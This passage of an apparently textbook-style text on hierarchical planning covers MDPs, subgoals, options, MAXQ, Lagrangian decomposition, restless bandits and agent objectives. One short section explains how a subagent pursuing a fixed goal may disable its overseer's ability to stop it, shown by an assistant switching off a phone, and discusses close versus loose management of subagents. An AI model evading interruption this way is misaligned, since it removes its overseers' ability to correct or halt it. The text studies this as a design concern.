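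Even with no feedback, modules that the agent can predict separately may still need a joint decision. Suppose water drains from an upper greenhouse into a lower one, so the owner can predict the upper greenhouse without knowing anything about the lower one. Heavy watering earns 6 in the upper greenhouse and light watering earns 5, but the runoff from heavy watering reduces the lower greenhouse's profit by 4, so light watering is better overall. The owner can still divide the work by calculating the best the lower greenhouse can do for each amount of runoff, then adding those values to the upper greenhouse's profits. This is variable elimination again, with the runoff as the interface, and it takes little computation only while the runoff can be described by a few values.

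## Splitting a plan over time: stages and subgoals

In the runoff example, the owner could plan the lower greenhouse separately because everything that reached it from above could be summarised by one of a few amounts of water. An agent can similarly split a plan at a moment in time. The interface is the state at that moment, and the agent can plan the earlier part separately if it knows how good each possible state is as a starting point for the rest.

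### One step at a time

Write V(s) for the highest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can get from state s onwards. V is called the value function. In an MDP, whatever the agent does first, the best it can do afterwards depends only on the state it reaches. If it takes action a and then acts as well as possible, it expects

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, do(a)) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. No policy that starts with a can do better, because replacing its later part with the best policy from each s′ never lowers the total. The best first action is therefore the one that makes this expression largest, and the maximum is V(s) itself:

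V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, do(a)) V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation. There is one for each state, and V is the only function that solves them all. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) credits this result to Richard Bellman in 1957. An agent that knows V can look one step ahead in each state and take the action with the highest total, and it will do as well as if it had compared whole plans.

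Suppose a crop is either strong or weak, and each day the owner either picks from it or feeds it. Picking from a strong crop earns 10 and leaves it strong with probability 0.2. Picking from a weak crop earns 4 and leaves it weak. Feeding costs 1, keeps a strong crop strong, and makes a weak crop strong with probability 0.9. The owner leaves after two days and doesn't discount.

On the second day there is no reason to feed, so a strong crop is worth 10 and a weak one 4. The owner puts these two values into the calculation for the first day:

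| Crop on the first day | Pick | Feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 15.2 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| Weak | 4 + 4 = 8 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.4 |

The owner should therefore feed a weak crop on the first day and pick it on the second. An owner who looked only at each day's earnings would pick the crop on both days and earn 8.

The method relies on the total reward being the sum of the daily rewards. If the owner cared only about earning at least 12 in total, the best choice on the second day could depend on the first day's earnings, and the state would have to include them.

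When there is no last day, the agent can use value iteration. It starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side of the equations and uses the results as its next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, 66 passes reduce that error to less than a thousandth of its original size.

But each pass has to visit every joint state, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of greenhouses. Splitting the plan into days doesn't reduce that number, because the whole joint state carries over from one day to the next. Boutilier and colleagues note that operations research analysts often avoid the difficulty by building a small model by hand that leaves out whatever they judge irrelevant.

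### Subgoals

An agent that only wants to get from one state to one goal can search forwards from where it is, without working out the value of every state. But with 10 choices at each of 12 steps, there are 10¹² possible paths, and checking a million a second would take more than 11 days.

Now suppose the agent knows three states to pass through on the way, each three steps after the last. Counting the goal as a fourth subgoal, the agent runs four searches of 10³ paths each, and these 4,000 paths take 4 milliseconds. A plan twice as long, with subgoals at the same spacing, takes 8,000 paths instead of 10²⁴. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that planning in levels can reduce search in this way, from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, and lists assumptions sufficient to guarantee this.

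The arithmetic assumes that the agent already knows the subgoals, that it can reach each from the one before, and that it won't have to undo one to reach another. If the third subgoal turns out to be unreachable from the second, the agent has to go back and look for a different route. It may also reach a subgoal in a way that keeps it from reaching the next. For example, a robot told to fill a tank might fill it and have no battery left for the next job. Even when all the assumptions hold, the shortest route through the subgoals may be longer than the shortest route overall.

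### Subgoals that interfere

The standard example of interference is the Sussman anomaly, which Chapman uses to introduce the problem of achieving several goals at once. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The agent wants A on B and B on C. It can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

An agent that achieves one goal and then the other, and refuses to undo the first, gets stuck in either order. If it first puts B on C, A is at the bottom of a stack of three and can't move. If it first takes C off A and puts A on B, B can't move because A is on it. An agent that is willing to undo a subgoal finishes in seven moves if it achieves "B on C" first, and in five if it achieves "A on B" first. The shortest plan takes three moves: moving C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first and last moves serve the goal "A on B" and the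 second serves "B on C", so the agent has to switch goals partway through.

Chapman's planning program, TWEAK, uses Earl Sacerdoti's idea of leaving the order of the steps open while building a plan, and adding constraints only when it finds a conflict. For example, putting A on B would stop B from moving, so B has to go onto C first. Putting B on C would stop C from moving, so C has to go onto the table before that. Ten steps with no fixed order can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, but Chapman gives a polynomial-time method for working out what will be true under all of them. He also proves that TWEAK finds a plan whenever one exists. This doesn't make planning tractable, since the program may still have to try many ways of resolving conflicts.

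In some problems, no order of subgoals avoids the interference. Korf (1985) observes that every known method for solving the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube has to break up parts it has already solved. He therefore searches for macro-operators, sequences of moves that the agent can use as single actions. A useful macro may disturb the solved parts while it runs, as long as it restores them by the end.

Subgoals can also be a bad choice even when they never conflict. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Backstrom and Jonsson, 1995) studies planners that first solve a simpler problem that ignores some facts, then use the intermediate states of that solution as subgoals. In the paper's example, the facts come in pairs and all start false. In each pair above the lowest, the planner can change one fact only while both facts in the pair below are false, and the other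 only while both are true. The goal is to make both facts in the top pair true.

The planner should start with the fact that needs the pair below to be false, since it already is. It then makes the pair below true and changes the other fact. Handling each pair this way, it solves a problem with twenty pairs in 40 actions. If it takes the two facts in the opposite order, it has to make the pair below true and then false again, and each of those changes causes the same double work further down, so twenty pairs take 2,097,150 actions. Both orders meet the usual requirements for a good hierarchy, because the planner never has to backtrack and never undoes a higher-level subgoal. Backstrom and Jonsson also prove that, among the orders a standard algorithm permits, it is NP-hard to pick the one that allows a shortest plan.

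### Options

When actions have uncertain effects, an agent needs subplans that can respond to what happens. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) adds these to an MDP and calls them options. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the agent can start the option only where there is a door, follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and stops once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

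An agent that chooses among options faces a semi-Markov decision process, which is like an MDP except that actions can take different lengths of time. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over o of [ R(s, o) + Σ γᵏ P(s′, k | s, do(o)) V(s′) ]

where R(s, o) is the expected discounted reward while option o runs, k is the number of steps it takes, and the sum runs over both k and the state s′ where it stops.

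Options can make value iteration faster because each pass carries the effect of a distant reward back by one choice, and one option can cover many steps. If the only reward is a hundred steps away, value iteration needs a hundred passes to carry its effect back to the start using ordinary actions, but only ten using options that last ten steps each.

If the agent keeps all its ordinary actions alongside the options, it can still find the best policy overall. But it then has more choices to evaluate in each state, and Dietterich points out that this may slow down learning. If the agent gives up the ordinary actions, it has fewer choices to evaluate, but it may no longer be able to follow the best policy.

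Committing to an option until it stops can also be a mistake. An owner who has decided to run the fan until evening should reconsider if the weather turns cool at noon. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can plan with whole options and then do better than it planned by interrupting them. At each step, it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is better. These checks use some of the computation that the option saved. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the same trade-off, in which an agent that deliberates less often saves computation but responds more slowly to changes.

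### Subtasks in MAXQ

In the simplest use of options, a programmer supplies the policy for each one. In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, the agent learns the policies. The programmer still specifies when each subtask ends and which actions and other subtasks it may use. The programmer also assigns a pseudo-reward to each state in which a subtask can end. This score guides learning within that subtask but doesn't count towards the agent's real reward.

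Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid that has to collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to one of the same four. With 25 squares for the taxi, five locations for the passenger (the four places and the taxi itself) and four destinations, there are 500 states. Each action has a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. The task divides into getting the passenger and delivering them, and both parts use a subtask for driving to a given place.

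The value of choosing subtask a while working on task i splits into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward during a, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for completing i afterwards. Suppose the passenger is one square from the taxi and seven squares from the destination. Driving to the passenger has a reward of −1, and so does picking them up. The delivery then takes seven moves and one action to let the passenger out, so its reward is 20 − 8 = 12. The total is −1 − 1 + 12 = 10.

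Splitting the value in this way lets each subtask ignore much of the state. Driving depends only on the taxi's position and the place it is heading for, which makes 100 combinations instead of 500, and what the taxi learns about driving applies to both halves of the trip. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than a method without subtasks when it could ignore irrelevant details. When it couldn't, it did about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from simplifying the state rather than from dividing the task over time.

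*H-JEPA* (2026) separates these two effects in agents that plan from images with learned models. The models have several levels, with higher levels representing a scene more abstractly. In one test, the agents planned at the lowest level without subgoals, and only the level used to measure distance to the goal varied. For every multilevel model in the test, measuring distance at some higher level made planning succeed more often. Dividing the task into subgoals also helped, partly by reducing computation. Comparing a full hierarchy with no hierarchy can't show how much each effect contributes.

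### Three standards of optimality

A hierarchy may rule out the best policy. For example, if a taxi has to finish one trip before starting another, it can't carry two passengers together when they are going the same way. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it is the best of those the hierarchy allows.

MAXQ is designed to meet a weaker standard, recursive optimality. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it uses. Dietterich shows the difference with a robot that starts in the left room of a two-room building and has to reach a goal in the right room. Each move carries a penalty of 1. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is two moves from the upper door but six from the lower one.

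Suppose the first subtask is to leave the left room, and both doors count as equally good. A robot two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one will leave by the lower door and reach the goal after 2 + 6 = 8 moves. Going through the upper door would take 4 + 2 = 6. The hierarchy allows this shorter route, but the robot doesn't take it because the subtask ignores the moves that come after the door.

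Giving the exits pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 solves the problem. These are the values V of the two exits, so the programmer would have to know part of the solution in advance. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guesses for these values, solves the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It eventually finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but it doesn't always take less time than solving the undivided problem. Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it lets an agent solve a subtask once, without considering where it will be used, and reuse the solution.

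### When a hierarchy provably saves work

*On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which dividing an MDP's states into regions makes learning and planning more efficient. The gain depends on how large the regions are, how many different kinds there are, and how many exits connect them. In one example, a robot collects rubbish in a building, and each floor is a region.

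Suppose the building has 100 floors with 50 states each, the floors come in four types, and each floor has two exits. For a robot that has to learn how the building works, the bound on total regret normally grows in proportion to the number of states, here 5,000. Wen and colleagues replace that number with M√K, where M is the size of the largest region including its exits and K is the number of types. Here M√K is 52 × √4 = 104. It would be 520 if every floor were different. This comparison is between upper bounds, so the actual reduction in regret may be larger or smaller.

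The robot first works out a few policies for each type of floor, each the best for one exit profile, which is an assumption about how much each exit is worth. It then plans over the exits alone. With four actions, ordinary value iteration takes on the order of 5 billion operations, while the divided method takes about 9 million with two exit profiles per type and about 200 exit states in total.

If the robot's starting point and policy always determine which exit it leaves by, one profile per exit is enough to make the divided plan fully optimal. If chance affects where the robot leaves, the best policy on a floor may depend on exactly how much each exit is worth. The loss is then at most Δ times the number of exit states, where Δ is the most the robot can lose in one region by choosing only from the policies it has prepared. The robot can reduce Δ by preparing more profiles, but the number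 it needs may grow exponentially with the number of exits in a region. If it considers 100 possible values for each exit, two exits give 10,000 profiles and ten exits give 10²⁰. Dividing the plan saves work only when few exits connect the regions, just as variable elimination saves work only when treewidth is low.

*Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses regions containing several states as subgoals, and points out that the high-level problem may then no longer be Markov. If the subgoal is "be in the corridor", what happens next may depend on which end of the corridor the robot is at, and that may depend on how it got there. The paper offers a cautious planning method with a guarantee, and a more practical one that alternates between planning over regions and learning how to move between them.

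A hierarchy can also be useful when an agent has many tasks. In *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), an agent has to learn to reach each of the N states on a ring. Storing the N solutions separately takes on the order of N² numbers, while building them from shared subtasks takes on the order of N log N. For 1,024 states, that is roughly 10,000 numbers instead of a million.

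In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) study ready-made sequences of actions in environments where nothing happens by chance and rewards are rare. They find, in theory and experiments, that these sequences help less when solutions are harder to compress, which roughly means that the solutions share fewer patterns.

Wen and colleagues assume the agent already knows how the problem divides and which regions are alike. *Discovering Temporal Structure* argues that an agent that has to find this out must use the hierarchy enough to make up for the effort of discovering it.

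### When a subtask works against the whole

An agent can perform each subtask perfectly while its overall plan fails. Dietterich gives an example in the two-room building, where the robot can now also move west and the subtask for the right room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in that room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left room. The subtask for the left room then sends it into the right room again, and it never reaches the goal. The programmer can fix this by counting only the goal as a success, but Dietterich warns that such mistakes are hard to avoid in more complex problems.

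In his own experiments, he gave a fixed penalty, such as −100, to any ending other than the subgoal. This worked well on the problems he tried, but a fixed penalty can become wrong when circumstances change. Suppose the greenhouse owner sends an assistant to fetch water for a crop worth 30. The tank turns out to be dry, and buying water would cost 50. An assistant who is penalised 100 for coming back without water will buy it, although the owner would rather lose the crop. The Bellman equation avoids this because it scores the end of each step by V, which accounts for the rest of the problem.

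An option with a fixed policy stops when the agent interrupts it, but a subtask that does its own planning, and perhaps sets its own subgoals, can be harder to stop. Suppose the assistant has a 90% chance of getting the water if the owner can't call off the job, and a 50% chance if the owner can. An assistant who cares only about the water will then switch off their phone, even if they don't want independence for its own sake.

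One remedy is to keep the subtask's goal up to date. If the owner tells the assistant that the penalty for failure is now only 30, the assistant will give up and come home. This works only if the owner learns about the dry tank and the assistant accepts the change.

Another remedy is to manage the subagent closely. A managed subagent works within a limited range of actions, reports what it is doing, and stops or changes course when its parent tells it to. An unmanaged one pursues its preferences without these limits. Most real arrangements fall in between. MAXQ has a simple form of management, since the taxi's driving subtask can't pick up passengers or let them out.

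Close management may make a subagent much less capable. Rules that block a few harmful actions often block many useful ones, and a subagent that is often blocked can't rely on its own plans. The parent could instead choose subagents that already value honesty and accept correction, and leave them free to work. But it would have to find out whether a subagent really has those values, which may be harder than supervising it. The evidence that freedom makes subagents more capable is informal, such as the common advice to managers not to micromanage. If freedom does have this effect, competition would favour loosely managed subagents even where nobody had good reason to trust them.

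### A million small steps

Dividing a plan into very small steps can also make it easier to correct mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this by having large language models solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed with more.

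The MAKER system prompts a model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the prompt until one answer has appeared three more times than any other. It discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), because these often come with confused reasoning.

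Suppose each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent, and there is only one wrong alternative. If the winning answer has to be k votes ahead, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, a system that accepted the first answer each time would have about a 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ chance of finishing without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises this to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%.

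Using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, MAKER solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. Errors weren't completely independent, since one step took 18 rounds of voting. When Meyerson and colleagues repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps.

They argue that dividing the task this finely is essential, because the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per request. For m moves per request, the cost is roughly proportional to 1 / pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the probability that the model gets a move right. With p = 0.999, asking for 100 moves at a time would add only about 10% to the cost, but asking for 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000. The formula assumes that the model is equally reliable on every move. In practice, models tend to make more mistakes as their answers get longer, so even 100 moves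 at a time could add much more than 10%.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition themselves, deciding in advance that each step would be one move. The strategy they put in every request determines the correct move. The puzzle also suits this method unusually well, because the next request only has to include the position of the disks and the previous move. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test whether models can carry out clear instructions, separately from whether the models can work out what to do. They write that it is an open question how a system could find the best decomposition for itself.

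## Splitting a decision between parts that share resources

An owner whose crew can work only so many hours a day can't plan each greenhouse separately, even if nothing passes between them, because an hour spent in one is lost to the others. Choosing which greenhouses to treat is the knapsack problem again, which is NP-hard. But the greenhouses compete only for hours, so if the owner subtracts the right amount from each treatment's expected benefit for every hour it takes, deciding on each greenhouse separately often gives the best plan or one close to it.

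### A price for crew hours

Suppose treating three greenhouses would gain 9, 6 and 4, and take 2, 2 and 1 crew hours respectively. The owner pretends that each hour costs λ and treats a greenhouse only if its gain exceeds the cost of its hours. Greenhouse 1 is worth treating if λ is below 9/2 = 4.5, greenhouse 2 if λ is below 3, and greenhouse 3 if λ is below 4.

| Price per hour | Greenhouses worth treating | Hours used | Total gain |
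| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 19 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Between 4 and 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Above 4.5 | None | 0 | 0 |

If the crew has 3 hours, any price between 3 and 4 selects greenhouses 1 and 3. This is the best set, and the owner can find it without checking the others. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, proved that a plan that is best at some price is also best among all plans that use no more of the resource. If another plan gained more without using more hours, it would also gain more after subtracting the charge for its hours, so the first plan wouldn't have been the best at that price.

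In general, let fᵢ(aᵢ) be the gain from action aᵢ in part i, gᵢ(aᵢ) the hours it takes, and b the hours available. The owner drops the limit on hours and instead adds λ times the unused hours, b − Σ gᵢ(aᵢ), to the total gain. The maximum of this new total is

D(λ) = λb + Σᵢ max over aᵢ of [fᵢ(aᵢ) − λgᵢ(aᵢ)]

Each maximum involves only one part, so the owner can make n yes-or-no choices with n small calculations per price instead of comparing 2ⁿ sets. This method is called Lagrangian decomposition, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. For any plan within the budget, the added term is zero or positive, so D(λ) is at least the value of the best such plan, whatever price the owner tries.

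To find a good price, the owner can raise it when the chosen plan uses too many hours and lower it when some are left over. *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems* (Fisher, 2004) describes the usual rule, which changes the price by a step size times the excess demand. With 3 hours available, a starting price of 0 and a step size of 0.7, the price goes to 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 and then 3.5, where demand is 3 hours. If the step sizes shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, D(λ) approaches its lowest value.

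### The duality gap

Now suppose the crew has 4 hours. The best set is greenhouses 1 and 2, which gains 15, but no price selects it. A price low enough to make greenhouse 2 worth treating also makes greenhouse 3 worth treating, and the plan then needs 5 hours. The lowest bound is at a price of 3:

D(3) = 3 × 4 + (9 − 6) + (6 − 6) + (4 − 3) = 16

The difference between 16 and 15 is the duality gap.

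The owner could gain the bound of 16 a day by meeting the budget only on average. Treating all three greenhouses on half of the days and only 1 and 3 on the other half would use (5 + 3)/2 = 4 hours and gain (19 + 13)/2 = 16 a day. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) likewise interprets the priced problem as a choice among randomised plans. The owner can achieve 16, closing the gap, if the crew can save unused hours for another day, but not otherwise.

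The gap also disappears, apart from some technical exceptions, when the problem is convex, which roughly means that the owner can divide each treatment as finely as they like and each extra hour gains no more than the one before. Yes-or-no choices violate this condition, but the gap they cause is limited when there are many small ones. With a single resource, the bound is the gain from taking greenhouses in order of gain per hour and counting a fraction of the first one that doesn't fit, so the gap is smaller than the gain from one greenhouse. With two greenhouses of each kind and 8 hours, there is no gap, because the owner can treat both of the first kind, both of the third and one of the second, for a gain of 32. The price of 3 makes the owner indifferent about the second kind, so the owner still has to decide which of those two to treat.

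Increasing returns can cause more trouble. Suppose each of two plots earns h² from h hours of work, up to 10 hours, and the crew has 15 hours. The best plan puts 10 hours into one plot and 5 into the other, and earns 125. But at any price below 10 per hour, each plot is worth 10 hours, and at any price above 10, neither is worth any. At exactly 10, the owner can work on one plot for 10 hours and earn 100, but nothing shows that the other 5 hours should go to the second plot. Everett called his method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is the best possible for the resources it uses. *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965) objected that when returns aren't convex, there may be no visible way to combine the separate solutions into even a reasonable approximation. Both points apply here, since 100 is the most that 10 hours can earn,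 but 5 of the owner's hours go unused.

Even with a gap, the prices are often useful. Fisher notes that when a plan nearly fits the budget, small changes often produce a good plan that does fit. In the 4-hour problem, dropping greenhouse 3 from the 5-hour plan gives the best set, which gains 15. Since the bound is 16, no other plan could gain more than 1 extra. Bounds also shorten an exact search. Any plan without greenhouse 1 gains at most 6 + 4 = 10, so once the owner has a plan worth 15, they can discard all such plans at once.

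### Prices over time

A weakly coupled MDP consists of several MDPs whose states change independently, but whose actions together must stay within a budget at every step. The owner can price that budget too. If action aᵢ in state sᵢ uses dᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) hours, the Bellman equation for each part becomes

Vᵢ(sᵢ) = max over aᵢ of [ Rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − λdᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ E(Vᵢ(sᵢ′) | sᵢ, do(aᵢ)) ]

With a budget of b hours at every step, the value of the whole problem is at most λb/(1 − γ) + Σᵢ Vᵢ(sᵢ). *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) gives the corresponding bound for the value of each action. For each price, the owner has no more state-action pairs to consider than if the greenhouses were independent.

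The separate policies may still require more hours on a given day than the crew has. The owner can then use the functions Vᵢ only to value tomorrow's states, and choose today's actions to maximise today's rewards plus those discounted values, within the hours available today. This one-day knapsack problem is usually far smaller than the original problem, but the resulting policy may not be optimal.

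The owner can get a tighter bound with more computation. Adelman and Mersereau compared the priced calculation with one that uses linear programming to choose the separate value functions together. Both approximate the value of the whole as a sum over the parts. The second gives a bound that is at least as tight, but *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) notes that the priced bound is easier to compute. In the review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, Niño-Mora (2023) reports that the difference was typically small in experiments, and that Brown and Zhang later found conditions that explain this.

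### One project at a time

In one family of weakly coupled problems, separate calculations give the exact optimum. Suppose a gardener has several projects and works on one each day. The multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, asks which project to work on when these conditions hold:

- The gardener works on exactly one project at each step.
- The other projects are frozen, so their states don't change.
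- The projects don't affect each other, and the gardener sees their states.
- The gardener maximises expected discounted reward with no last day.

Gittins and Jones proved that each state of each project has a number, now called its Gittins index, such that it is optimal to always work on the project whose current state has the highest index. The index depends only on that project, so ten projects with 4 states each need only 40 indices.

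The index is the highest daily charge at which the project is still worth starting, if the gardener may stop whenever they like. Equivalently,

index(s) = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted days before stopping)

For example, suppose a new crop earns nothing on its first day, and then turns out to earn either 10 a day forever or nothing, with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, a gardener who stops after a bad result expects a discounted reward of ½ × 0.9 × 100 = 45 over 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 10 = 5.5 discounted days, so the index is 45/5.5 ≈ 8.2. The gardener should try the crop even if another job reliably pays 8 a day, although the crop's average earnings never exceed 5 a day. Trying the crop first and switching to the safe job if it fails is worth 45 + 4.5 × 8 = 81, compared with 80 for working only on the safe job.

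Richard Weber's proof, one of several that Niño-Mora cites, again uses prices. In it, the gardener pays a charge for each day spent on a project. The charge starts at the project's index, so the gardener can at best break even on that project. Whenever the index falls below the current charge, the charge is lowered to match it, which makes continuing just worthwhile again. Under these charges, no policy's expected rewards can exceed its expected charges.

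The charge on each project never rises, and because waiting projects don't change, the sequence of charges on one project doesn't depend on when the gardener works on the others. A gardener who always works on the project with the highest index pays the highest charges first, which makes the discounted total of charges as large as possible. The gardener also never leaves a project while its index is above its charge, and so breaks even. This policy therefore earns the largest possible total.

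With two gardeners, the argument fails. Suppose projects A and B each pay 10 after one day's work, and C pays nothing on its first day and 18 on its second. The index of A and B is 10, and that of C is 16.2/1.9 ≈ 8.5. If they follow the index, the gardeners do A and B on the first day and then C, for a total of 20 + 0.81 × 18 = 34.6. They would earn more by doing A and starting C on the first day, then doing B and finishing C on the second, for a total of 10 + 0.9 × 28 = 35.2.

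The theorem can also fail when the agent chooses how to work on a project as well as when. Niño-Mora reports that Whittle extended the proof to such projects under a further condition, which is roughly that the best way to work on each project doesn't depend on how good the alternatives are.

### Projects that change while they wait

Most greenhouses keep changing when nobody visits them. Whittle's restless bandits allow for this by letting projects change state while they wait, and they let M of the N projects be active at each step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for such problems is PSPACE-hard, even when nothing happens by chance.

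Whittle relaxed the problem by requiring M projects to be active only on average. He introduced a subsidy λ for each project that rests, which has the same effect as a charge for working on it. The Whittle index of a state is the subsidy at which working and resting are equally good. He proposed working on the M projects with the highest indices.

Suppose a greenhouse earns 10 a day when its pipes are clear and nothing when they are blocked. Without a visit, clear pipes block by the next day with probability 0.2, and blocked pipes stay blocked. A visit ensures that the pipes are clear the next day. The owner wants to maximise average daily earnings. Clearing blocked pipes gives 5 clear days on average, so the index of the blocked state is 5 × 10 = 50. The index of the clear state is 0.2 × 10 = 2. A second kind of greenhouse earns 20 a day when clear, but its pipes block with probability 0.5,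 so its indices are 40 when blocked and 10 when clear. If both kinds are blocked and the crew can visit only one, the policy sends it to the first kind, even though the second earns twice as much per clear day.

These indices make sense when raising the subsidy only adds states in which resting is best. Whittle called this property indexability. Some restless projects lack it, so the best action in a state can switch from resting to working as the subsidy rises. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm* (2020) identifies several families that have the property, including some where working on a project resets it. It also gives a method for computing the indices of any indexable project with K states in time of order K³.

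The policy can work well with many projects because independent chance events tend to average out. If the owner visits each greenhouse of the first kind exactly when its pipes are blocked, one in six needs a visit on a typical day. With 100 greenhouses, that means about 17 visits, with a standard deviation of about 4. With 10,000, it means about 1,667 visits, with a standard deviation of only 37. A crew of fixed size then does nearly as well as one whose size can vary from day to day around the same average.

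Whittle conjectured that for indexable projects, the loss per project would vanish as N and M grow in proportion. Weber and Weiss showed that this is false in general, but proved that it holds for identical projects if, in the limit of very many projects, the fractions in each state settle to the same values from every starting point. If the fractions can keep cycling, the index policy may go on losing value however many projects there are. Their condition is usually hard to check, though they proved that it always holds for projects with three states. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) observes that most applied work doesn't prove that the index is nearly optimal for its problem, and often relies on simulations instead.

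Later policies avoid some of these requirements. Verloop's priority rules don't need indexability, although they still need the fractions to settle. For problems with a last day, Zhang and Frazier found policies whose total loss grows at most like √N, so multiplying the number of projects by 100 cuts the bound on the loss per project to a tenth. Under a further condition, the total loss stays bounded. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) proves that for projects of different kinds with more than two actions, the probability of straying from a predictable path under suitably smooth policies falls exponentially as the system grows.

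This averaging doesn't help with events that hit every project at once. Brown and Zhang studied projects whose rewards and shared budget depend on a common outside condition, such as a heatwave that affects every greenhouse. Niño-Mora reports that their priced policy didn't become optimal as the number of projects grew, but that a policy based on a relaxation that tracks the common condition did.

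### Objectives for separate decision-makers

So far one owner has done all the calculations. If separate managers make the decisions, each needs an objective that leads to good results for the whole. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) shows that giving each manager a share of the total as its objective isn't enough, even if the shares add up exactly to that total.

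In one of their examples, six travellers can choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow road, with a cost of 10x per traveller when x people use it, and a wide road, with a cost of 50 + x. The travellers split evenly, so each has a cost of 30 + 53 = 83. A new road with a cost of 10 + x then lets travellers take both narrow roads. The first traveller to switch reduces their own cost from 83 to 81, but the extra congestion raises the total for all six from 498 to 524. Others switch until two travellers use each of the three possible routes and everyone's cost is 92. This is Braess' paradox, in which adding a road makes every journey worse.

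Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored if any change by one agent alone raises that agent's objective exactly when it raises the total utility. Giving every agent the total utility as its objective meets this condition, but makes learning difficult. Suppose a hundred managers run greenhouses whose daily profits vary independently and by similar amounts. A manager who sees only the total profit needs about a hundred times as many days to measure the effect of a change as one who sees their own greenhouse's profit.

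A difference utility removes much of this noise:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent i's part set to a fixed value)

Here z describes what all the agents do. The second term doesn't depend on agent i's choice, so if only agent i changes its choice, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call this version the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. Switching would lower the first traveller's utility by 26, the full increase in total cost, so that traveller stays on the old route.

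When a decision has later effects, the second term must also fix everything the decision influences. In data networks, for example, today's traffic can slow down tomorrow's, so even routing that minimises the total cost of current traffic can do badly over time. The fixed version of the world serves only to subtract something the agent can't change, so it need not be physically possible and is not a prediction of what would happen under an intervention.

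In Wolpert and Tumer's simulations, routers that learned from approximate difference utilities almost always avoided Braess' paradox. Routers that sent each packet along the lowest-cost path had costs up to 32% higher, even though they had better information about the traffic. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes another difference utility, which subtracts the average result over the agent's possible actions. It also notes that, in general, no choice of objectives can both be factored and remove all the noise for every agent.

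Good objectives don't ensure good coordination either. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, explains that when no agent in a factored system can gain by changing alone, no single agent's change can raise the total, but several agents changing together might still raise it. Suppose two managers together earn 10 with the old crop, 12 if both switch to a new one, and nothing if only one switches. If both grow the old crop, neither has a reason to switch alone. Prices are also harder to interpret when agents respond to each other strategically, because the multiplier then no longer measures what an extra unit of the resource is worth to an agent, according to *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource*.

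### Effects outside the price

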